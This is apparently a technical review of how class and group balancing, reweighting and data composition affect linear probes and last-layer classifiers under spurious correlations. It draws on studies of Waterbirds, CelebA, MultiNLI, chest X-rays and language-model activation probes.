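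Adding whitening to deep feature reweighting (DFR) improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds but did not significantly improve it on CelebA or MultiNLI. Of the three, Waterbirds is the closest to a probe trained on few examples. In this study's version of the dataset, the validation set keeps the correlation between bird type and background and contains only 13 waterbirds on land, so a balanced subset can have at most 52 pictures for 2,048 features. On the other two datasets, balancing had already reduced the classifier's reliance on high-variance directions, which left less for whitening to correct.

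### What studies of language-model probes show

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's activations as a large set of mostly inactive features, improve probing when training data are scarce or imbalanced. They trained probes on the last-token activations of the language model Gemma-2-9B for 113 yes-or-no tasks, varying the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and, separately, the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. Adding probes on sparse autoencoder features to the available methods gave no average improvement at any sample size or class ratio. Logistic regression on the raw activations was most often the best method when data were plentiful and balanced.

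The study did not compare balancing methods, and its design would hide most of their effects. Its test sets had the same class ratio as the training sets, and it used AUC, which does not depend on the threshold that unequal classes mainly distort. It also did not measure accuracy by group.

It did uncover shortcuts in the datasets. In a task separating human-written from machine-written text, the machine-written examples more often ended in a period, and the logistic regression probe responded most strongly to punctuation. In three news-classification tasks, a single autoencoder feature that tracked text length reached an AUC of about 0.99. A probe could therefore score almost perfectly on these tasks by measuring length, and a test set with the same correlation would not reveal the shortcut.

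*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a max-margin probe may use features correlated with a concept even when the concept's own features separate the training data perfectly, so that using other features would not improve accuracy. This can happen because of the examples closest to the boundary of the best classifier that uses only the concept's own features. If the correlated features can separate those examples by label, giving these features some weight widens the margin.

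In the six-point example, the points nearest the core-only classifier's boundary are (1, 2) and (−1, −2). The spurious feature agrees with the label at both points, and the max-margin classifier used that feature. After those two points were deleted, the nearest points included minority examples, where the spurious feature disagrees with the label, and the max-margin classifier ignored the feature. Minority examples therefore keep this kind of probe from using a spurious feature only if they lie close enough to the boundary, whatever their weight. They are even less effective when there are thousands of features, because some combination of correlated features can probably separate a small number of boundary examples.

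Kumar and colleagues measured the problem with a spuriousness score, which compares a classifier's accuracy on minority examples with that of a clean classifier, trained on data where the other attribute is constant. In the running example, this would mean training the clean classifier only on long statements, 270 true and 30 false. If the clean classifier is right on 90% of minority examples and the other classifier on 60%, the score is 1 − 60/90 ≈ 0.33.

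Kumar and colleagues also showed that a contaminated probe can cause errors in methods that rely on it. Some methods try to remove a concept from a network by repeatedly fitting a probe for it and deleting the probe's direction from the features. Kumar and colleagues applied one such method to classifiers that did not use the concept at all. On artificial text where the concept was sentence length, accuracy on the main task eventually fell to 50%, and it fell faster when the correlation was stronger. The probes had included features of the main task, so the method deleted those too.

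Two studies from October 2026 compare forms of class balancing on language-model activations. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) tested whether, with very few positive examples, it is better to keep all the negatives or only an equal number. The table shows how much keeping all the negatives changed the results, averaged over the five probes with the highest AUC. The SMS messages test whether spam probes generalize to another source.

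| Test data | AUC, 1–10 positives | Recall, 1–10 positives | AUC, 50–150 positives | Recall, 50–150 positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron-Spam, emails | +0.045 | +0.093 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| MASK, lying by language models | +0.055 | +0.034 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| SMS spam, a different source | +0.012 | −0.031 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

Discarding negatives hurts most when positives are scarce, as the variance of the difference-in-means direction shows. With 5 positives and 1,000 negatives, the variance is 0.201σ² per feature. Cutting the negatives to 5 raises it to 0.4σ². Unequal class sizes do not bias this direction, although unequal group sizes do, so discarding negatives only adds noise. Keeping all the negatives helped less or not at all on the SMS messages, where recall fell slightly.

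Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, compared linear probes for detecting unsafe responses, trained with and without class weighting. They used 600 training prompts each from BeaverTails and Toxic-chat, and represented each response by its distances to 600 reference examples. Weighting changed AUC by +0.4 points on BeaverTails and −0.2 on Toxic-chat. When they applied the probes to a different language model, the changes were −2.1 and −0.9 points. Weighting therefore brought no general benefit, even though the classes were heavily unequal. This fits the theory for unequal classes, because AUC does not depend on the threshold. Class balancing substantially helped a probe that also learned which tokens to attend to, but the simpler linear probe was still better overall.

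No one appears to have published a comparison of group subsampling, group weighting and group-balanced sampling on language-model probes. The best available guidance comes from the theory and the last-layer experiments, most of which used images. The class-balancing results cannot replace such a comparison because those experiments included no correlation that balancing could remove.

Many probing studies use class weights. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) trained small two-layer networks to predict whether a model's intermediate answers were correct, and multiplied the usual class ratio by a tuned factor. *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (2026) used scikit-learn's balanced weights for five classes of words in fiction. The rarest class, causality, had 17 training examples with a weight of 41.89 each, about 150 times the weight of the most common class. Each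 of the 17 then carried 1/85 of the total loss, so a single odd or mislabelled example could noticeably affect the probe.

The number of examples can also overstate how much information a training set contains. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on language models that use tools, gave every scenario equal total weight before adding class weights, so that scenarios with more responses would not dominate. Each model's validation set had 2,560 responses but only 16 scenarios. Similarly, 30 short true statements written from three templates may contain little more information than three independent ones.

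### Groups with no examples

Reweighting and resampling cannot compensate for a group with no training examples. The weight n/(G × n_g) is undefined because n_g is zero, subsampling every group to the size of the smallest leaves no data, and balanced sampling has no examples to draw from that group. The remaining options depend on how many groups are missing.

Suppose the 600 statements had included no short true ones, leaving 270 long true, 30 long false and 270 short false. The unbalanced difference in means is then t + 0.9ℓ. Software that computes weights only for the groups present in the data would give these three equal total weight. All the true statements are long, but long statements carry only half the weight among the false ones, so the direction becomes t + 0.5ℓ. The probe therefore still contains half the length shift, even though the groups appear balanced.

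Using only the long statements solves this, as with the clean probes of Kumar and colleagues. The difference between the means of the 270 long true and 30 long false statements has expected value t and variance 0.037σ² per feature, twice the variance of the balanced direction with all four groups. This remedy assumes that truth shifts short and long statements in the same way, which cannot be tested with these data.

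If both minority groups are empty, every true statement is long and every false one is short. The difference is t + ℓ under any weighting, so the researcher cannot separate the two shifts without new examples or outside knowledge of the direction ℓ. Kumar and colleagues point to counterfactual examples, which change one attribute of an existing text and keep the rest, but note that the result depends on how varied these examples are. For length, a researcher could shorten some true statements and pad some false ones.

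Even a few minority statements in the training set can help. In the additive example with 4,000 features, a probe trained without minority statements classifies 50% of them correctly. Adding five statements to each empty group and weighting all groups equally would raise this to about 80%.

Empty groups are also a problem in testing, because worst-group accuracy is undefined if a group has no test examples. Taking the minimum over the remaining groups may leave out the one where the probe fails. Resampling can empty a group that is present in the full data. For example, if all the short true statements came from one of 16 scenarios, about 36% of bootstrap samples (16 scenarios drawn at random with replacement) would contain none of them.

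## Experiments that vary the group proportions

Subsampling, loss weighting and balanced sampling usually equalize the groups' sizes or total weights. In Hill and colleagues' experiments on MultiNLI, however, accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size, which suggests that equal groups are not always best. This finding matters most to researchers still collecting data, because they can choose which examples to add.

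### Why equal groups need not be best

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, modelled the expected loss on group g as

σ_g² / n_g^p + τ_g² / n^q + δ_g,

where n_g is the number of training examples from the group and n is the total. The first term shrinks only with examples from the group itself, the second shrinks with examples from any group, and no amount of data removes the third. The constants σ_g, τ_g and δ_g can differ between groups.

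If n is fixed, the group proportions affect only the first term. If group g makes up a share γ_g of the test data, the average test loss is lowest when the training shares are proportional to (γ_g σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)). On a balanced test set, equal training shares are therefore best only if σ_g is the same for all groups. With p = 1, a group whose σ_g² is four times as large should get twice as many examples. If σ_g is the same for all groups but the test set is not balanced, small groups should make up a larger share of the training data than of the test data. With two groups and p = 1, for example, a group that makes up 10% of the test data should make up 25% of the training data.

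Rolf and colleagues varied one group's share of the training set from 0% to 100% on five datasets, while keeping the training set the same size. They defined groups by an attribute alone, such as a patient's age or a book's genre. The average loss barely changed over a wide middle range, but the losses of individual groups changed much more. On a dataset of small images, the average loss rose sharply only when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training set. Loss weighting and group DRO helped most when one group was almost absent, but they helped less than choosing the group proportions well.

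In a set of 16,965 skin images, 7,401 came from a study that contained only benign lesions. Leaving that study out raised the classifier's AUC on the other images from 0.890 to 0.905. Rolf and colleagues suggest that differences in how common malignant lesions were may partly explain such effects.

### Compositions that do as well as balance

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, calculate how the composition affects a linear classifier in a Gaussian model. The label y shifts the core features and the attribute a shifts the spurious ones, where both are +1 or −1. The separability m₁ is the squared distance from the midpoint between the two classes to either class center, measured in standard deviations of the core features. The separability m₂ is the same quantity for the attribute. The classifier is the linear one that would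 be most accurate on the training mix with unlimited data. If it gives the spurious features a relative weight of τ and has intercept b, its accuracy in group (y, a) is

Φ((m₁ + yaτm₂ + yb) / √(m₁ + τ²m₂)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

Pan and colleagues judge compositions by adjusted accuracy, the average of the four group accuracies. With m₁ = m₂ = 2, equal groups give an adjusted accuracy of 0.921. The best tenth of the compositions on their grid all score at least 0.918, so many unequal compositions come very close to the result for equal groups.

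No group proportions can do better than equal ones in this model, because a classifier trained on equal groups maximizes this average, but some unequal proportions do just as well. If the classes are equal in size and the attribute is equally common in both, the attribute carries no information about the label, so the best classifier ignores it. A training set in which 90% of true statements and 90% of false statements are long would therefore work as well as one in which half of each are long.

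Meeting this condition can preserve much more data than group subsampling, which keeps 5,548 CelebA pictures, 1,387 from each group. Keeping 22,880 women and 1,387 men in each hair-color class would also remove the correlation and keep 48,534 pictures. Under the model, this is guaranteed to work only if data is unlimited and blond hair shifts the features equally for women and men. It preserves no extra data for the 600 statements, because the two minority groups are equally small and limit each class to 30 statements of each length.

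Adjusted accuracy also makes a nearly balanced training set look better for the worst group than it is. The table shows the solution to the model's equations for the 600 statements as the two minority groups grow, with 270 statements in each majority group and no balancing.

| Statements in each minority group | Share where length matches truth | Adjusted accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
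| 30 | 90% | 87.7% | 78.7% |
| 60 | 82% | 90.1% | 84.5% |
| 90 | 75% | 91.1% | 87.1% |
| 180 | 60% | 92.0% | 90.6% |
| 270 | 50% | 92.1% | 92.1% |

With 180 statements in each minority group, adjusted accuracy is 0.1 points below its maximum, while worst-group accuracy is 1.5 points below its own. When the groups are nearly balanced, the majority groups gain about as much accuracy as the minority groups lose, so average accuracy barely changes.

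Pan and colleagues then trained whole networks on 343 compositions of each of four datasets: synthetic versions of Waterbirds and UrbanCars (cars on urban or rural backgrounds), and subsets of CelebA and CivilComments. They varied the share of positive labels and, within each class, the share of examples whose attribute matched the label, each in seven steps from 12.5% to 87.5%. Many unequal compositions performed as well as the balanced one. On Waterbirds, training with equal groups gave an adjusted accuracy of 95.3%, and the best tenth of compositions gave 95.9% to 96.6%.

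Picking the best of 343 single runs favors runs that scored well by chance. Repeating the top compositions with three random starts gave averages from 95.4% to 96.5%, so any advantage over balance is small. In the model, no composition beats balance, so any advantage would have to come from something the model omits, such as limited data or groups that differ in difficulty.

### A rule for choosing which group to add to

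The same model gives a rule for improving an existing dataset:

1. Train a model on the current data and measure its accuracy in each of the four groups.
2. Find the values of m₁, m₂, τ and b that reproduce these four accuracies.
3. Calculate how a small change in the composition would change τ and b, and through them the adjusted accuracy.
4. Move the composition a small step in the direction of the steepest increase, and repeat step 3 from there.
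5. Add or remove examples to match the new composition.

For the 600 statements, this rule leads to the same additions as balancing. The classes are the same size and length is equally misleading in both, so by symmetry the steepest improvement comes from adding equally to the two minority groups. The two methods differ when the classes are unequal in size or the correlation is stronger in one class.

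Pan and colleagues compared the rule with moving straight towards equal groups, from three starting compositions on each dataset. After 15 steps, the rule gave higher worst-group accuracy in all 12 comparisons, by 1.4 to 12.2 points. Its advantage in adjusted accuracy at that step was significant at the 5% level in seven. Pan and colleagues chose starting points where the theory predicted a large difference, so the results show that the rule can help but not how often it will.

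They also used the rule to choose a target for resampling. The test used 9,000 synthetic Waterbirds images in groups of 1,124, 28, 6,404 and 1,444.

| Training data | Examples, counting copies | Adjusted accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9,000 | 0.766 | 0.376 |
| Oversampling to equal groups | 25,616 | 0.768 | 0.366 |
| Oversampling to the new target | 13,871 | 0.821 | 0.541 |
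| Undersampling to equal groups | 112 | 0.777 | 0.837 |
| Undersampling to the new target | 454 | 0.901 | 0.848 |

The published figures for undersampling to equal groups cannot be right, because they put the worst group's accuracy above the average of all groups. The two numbers may have been swapped. If so, the new target raised worst-group accuracy by 7 points, from 0.777 to 0.848, rather than by 1 point.

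The group sizes may explain why the new target worked. The undersampled set has 190 and 28 images in one class and 209 and 27 in the other. The classes are nearly equal in size, and the more common background makes up 87% of one and 89% of the other. The new target nearly removes the correlation between class and background without making the backgrounds equally common, so it keeps four times as many images as equal group sizes would. Oversampling to the new target repeats each of the 28 rarest images about 31 times, instead of 229 times with equal groups. The experiment does not separate the effect of the new proportions from the effects of more data and less repetition.

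The test closest to probing used last-layer retraining. Pan and colleagues took four methods, including DFR and AFR, and replaced the usual composition of the retraining data with their own while keeping its size the same. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA stayed about the same or improved.

The rule depends on the estimates of m₁ and m₂, which can be poor when data are noisy or training is unstable. Three of the four published estimates of m₂ are round numbers (8.0, 2.0 and 2.0), which may mean the solver stopped at a preset value. Changing the estimates by 10% in one example altered the path, but the rule still did better than balancing overall. A version that uses only the sign of each change gave the same result for all of these estimates. The rule also optimizes adjusted accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, and the calculations become much harder with more attributes.

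### Learning the weights from a small labelled set

*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* presents GSR, a method that learns a separate weight for each example instead of setting target group proportions. GSR trains a network on about 90% of the training data and uses the rest to refit the last layer. Neither part needs group labels. It uses half of the group-labeled validation set to guide the weights and the other half to select the final model.

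GSR starts with equal weights for all examples and refits the last layer with an L2 penalty. It then calculates how the loss L_g on each labelled group would change if the weight ω_i of example i rose slightly and the layer were refitted:

dL_g/dω_i = −∇L_g · H⁻¹∇ℓ_i.

Here ∇ℓ_i is the gradient of the example's loss, ∇L_g is the gradient of the group's loss, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted training loss. This quantity is called an influence function. A negative value means giving the example more weight would lower the group's loss, so GSR raises the example's weight. GSR gives priority to the groups with the highest loss, sets any negative weights to zero, and repeats the process. The calculation is practical because the last layer has few parameters and the penalty gives the fit a single solution.

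| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSR | 92.9% | 87.0% | 78.5% | 71.7% | 82.5% |
| GSR without H | 87.5% | 86.3% | 74.7% | 68.9% | 79.4% |
| DFR | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% | 81.5% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 70.0% | 82.0% |

GSR's 1-point lead over DFR comes mainly from MultiNLI, where equal groups had already worked poorly. GSR also refits the layer on held-out training examples, which DFR does not use, so the weights may not explain the whole gain.

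The weights of the minority groups rose during training, and those of majority groups with a clear spurious correlation generally fell, but the groups' total weights did not become equal. One reason is that GSR weights examples by their usefulness, which varies widely within a group. In a test with some held-out examples deliberately mislabelled, nearly all the mislabelled minority examples in Waterbirds ended up with weights close to zero. Group balancing would have given them the same large weights as correctly labelled ones. Worst-group accuracy fell only slightly even with 40% of the class labels wrong.

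The unequal totals are weak evidence that equal totals would have done worse. The groups start at their natural shares, and the method uses validation accuracy to choose which step's model to keep, so the final weights may reflect the starting point. Many different sets of weights can also produce nearly the same classifier. The earlier formulas for optimal loss weights give a more direct reason to use unequal totals, because those weights depend on sample size, noise and the number of features.

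### When the group shares hardly matter

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) measured how much a group's accuracy depends on its share of the training data. They used colored digits, chest X-rays, skin photographs and online comments. For each attribute, they fine-tuned models on 11 equally sized datasets, across which one group's share rose from 0% to 100%. They ran each setting nine times and fitted a straight line to the results.

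When they trained only the last layer, raising a group's share of the training set from 0% to 100% changed its balanced accuracy by at most about 2 points. When they fine-tuned the whole network, the change reached 13 points for the source of the skin photographs and 9 points for comments that mentioned sexual orientation, but was less than half a point for sex and race in the chest X-rays. Neither a group's original share nor its original accuracy consistently predicted how much its accuracy would change.

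The separation between groups in the network's features was a better predictor. Alloula and colleagues measured it by the total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to the same event. They compared the groups within each class so that differences in label would not count. They prove that if this distance is at most ε, two classifiers on the same features can differ in their accuracy on a group by at most 2ε plus the difference in their overall accuracy. This is because being classified correctly is an event in feature space, so its probability can differ between the groups by at most ε.

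The bound is often loose, and small samples tend to overstate the distance. The experiments are stronger evidence because, across attributes, separation correlated with sensitivity to group shares. In two large pretrained models for chest X-rays, balancing by imaging procedure or view raised group accuracy by about 2 to 3 points, while balancing by sex or race had little effect.

These groups contain both labels, so the experiments did not directly vary the correlation between label and attribute. The small last-layer effects are consistent with the Gaussian model, in which an attribute's share does not matter as long as it is the same in both classes. The theorem also suggests a check before balancing, which is to fit one probe for length on the true statements and another on the false ones. If neither does better than chance on new statements, a linear truth probe probably cannot use length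 as a shortcut.

### Which groups to balance

*Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* trained 306 models to test how the way groups are defined affects the result. In its chest X-ray task, the label was fluid around the lungs, the spurious attribute was a pacemaker, and the second attribute was the patient's sex. The pacemaker matched the label in 95% of images of one sex and 80% of images of the other. Three other datasets had the same structure. The test data contained all eight combinations of label, spurious attribute and second attribute equally often.

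The table shows the lower of the accuracies on the two values of the second attribute, averaged over the four datasets and two methods, resampling and group DRO. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the resampled training mix is from the test mix.

| Groups used for balancing | Divergence after resampling | Lower accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.527 | 70.5% |
| Second attribute | 0.527 | 69.4% |
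| Second attribute and label | 0.527 | 69.9% |
| Spurious attribute and label | 0.113 | 77.9% |
| Both attributes and label | 0 | 79.2% |

Resampling by sex left the training mix unchanged because men and women were already equal in number and equally likely to have the disease. A researcher might still try it after seeing different accuracies for men and women. The study describes such groupings as harmful, but these averages fell by about 1 point, which is less than the standard deviations of about 2 points.

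Balancing the label with the spurious attribute, the pacemaker, removed their overall correlation but not their correlation within each sex. The pacemaker still matched the label in 73% of the images of one sex and 36% of the images of the other. A linear probe can exploit this only if its features encode the combination of sex and pacemaker, which may be why also balancing by sex brought only a small further gain.

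### Collecting minority examples instead of discarding majority ones

As the effective sample sizes showed, loss weighting benefits far more from new minority statements than from new majority ones. Subsampling also benefits, because with 30 more statements in each minority group it can keep 240 statements instead of 120. The Gaussian model predicts that these additions would raise worst-group accuracy from 78.7% to 84.5% even without balancing.

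Under equal group weights, one more example in group g lowers the variance of the balanced loss by roughly σ_g² / (G²n_g²), where σ_g² is now the variance of the loss within the group. If this variance is the same in all groups, adding an example to a group of 30 lowers the variance of the balanced loss about 80 times as much as adding one to a group of 270. Rolf and colleagues prove that, for a fixed classifier and equally important groups, the best group sizes are proportional to σ_g, so a group whose losses have twice the standard deviation should have twice as many examples.

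The best proportions also depend on cost. If one example from group g costs c_g, the same calculation gives sizes proportional to σ_g/√c_g. Suppose each minority statement costs nine units, each majority statement costs one, and the budget is 600 units. Four equal groups would contain 30 statements each, for an effective sample size of 120. Two minority groups of 25 and two majority groups of 75 cost the same and, with loss weighting, give an effective sample size of 150. This advantage depends on the weights having their intended effect, so a logistic regression would need a sufficiently strong penalty.

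The new examples must combine the right label with the right attribute. If a researcher collects more short statements from the same source, about one in ten will be true, so getting 30 new short true statements would require collecting about 300.

Pilot data give unreliable estimates of the best group proportions. Rolf and colleagues fitted their scaling law to 2,500 reviews from each of two book genres and used it to choose the composition of larger training sets. On average, the chosen compositions gave a lower worst-group loss than equal groups or population shares did. But across ten pilot samples, the recommended share of one genre ranged from 0.02% to 4% for a new set of 5,000 reviews, and from 0.002% to 82% for a set of 40,000.
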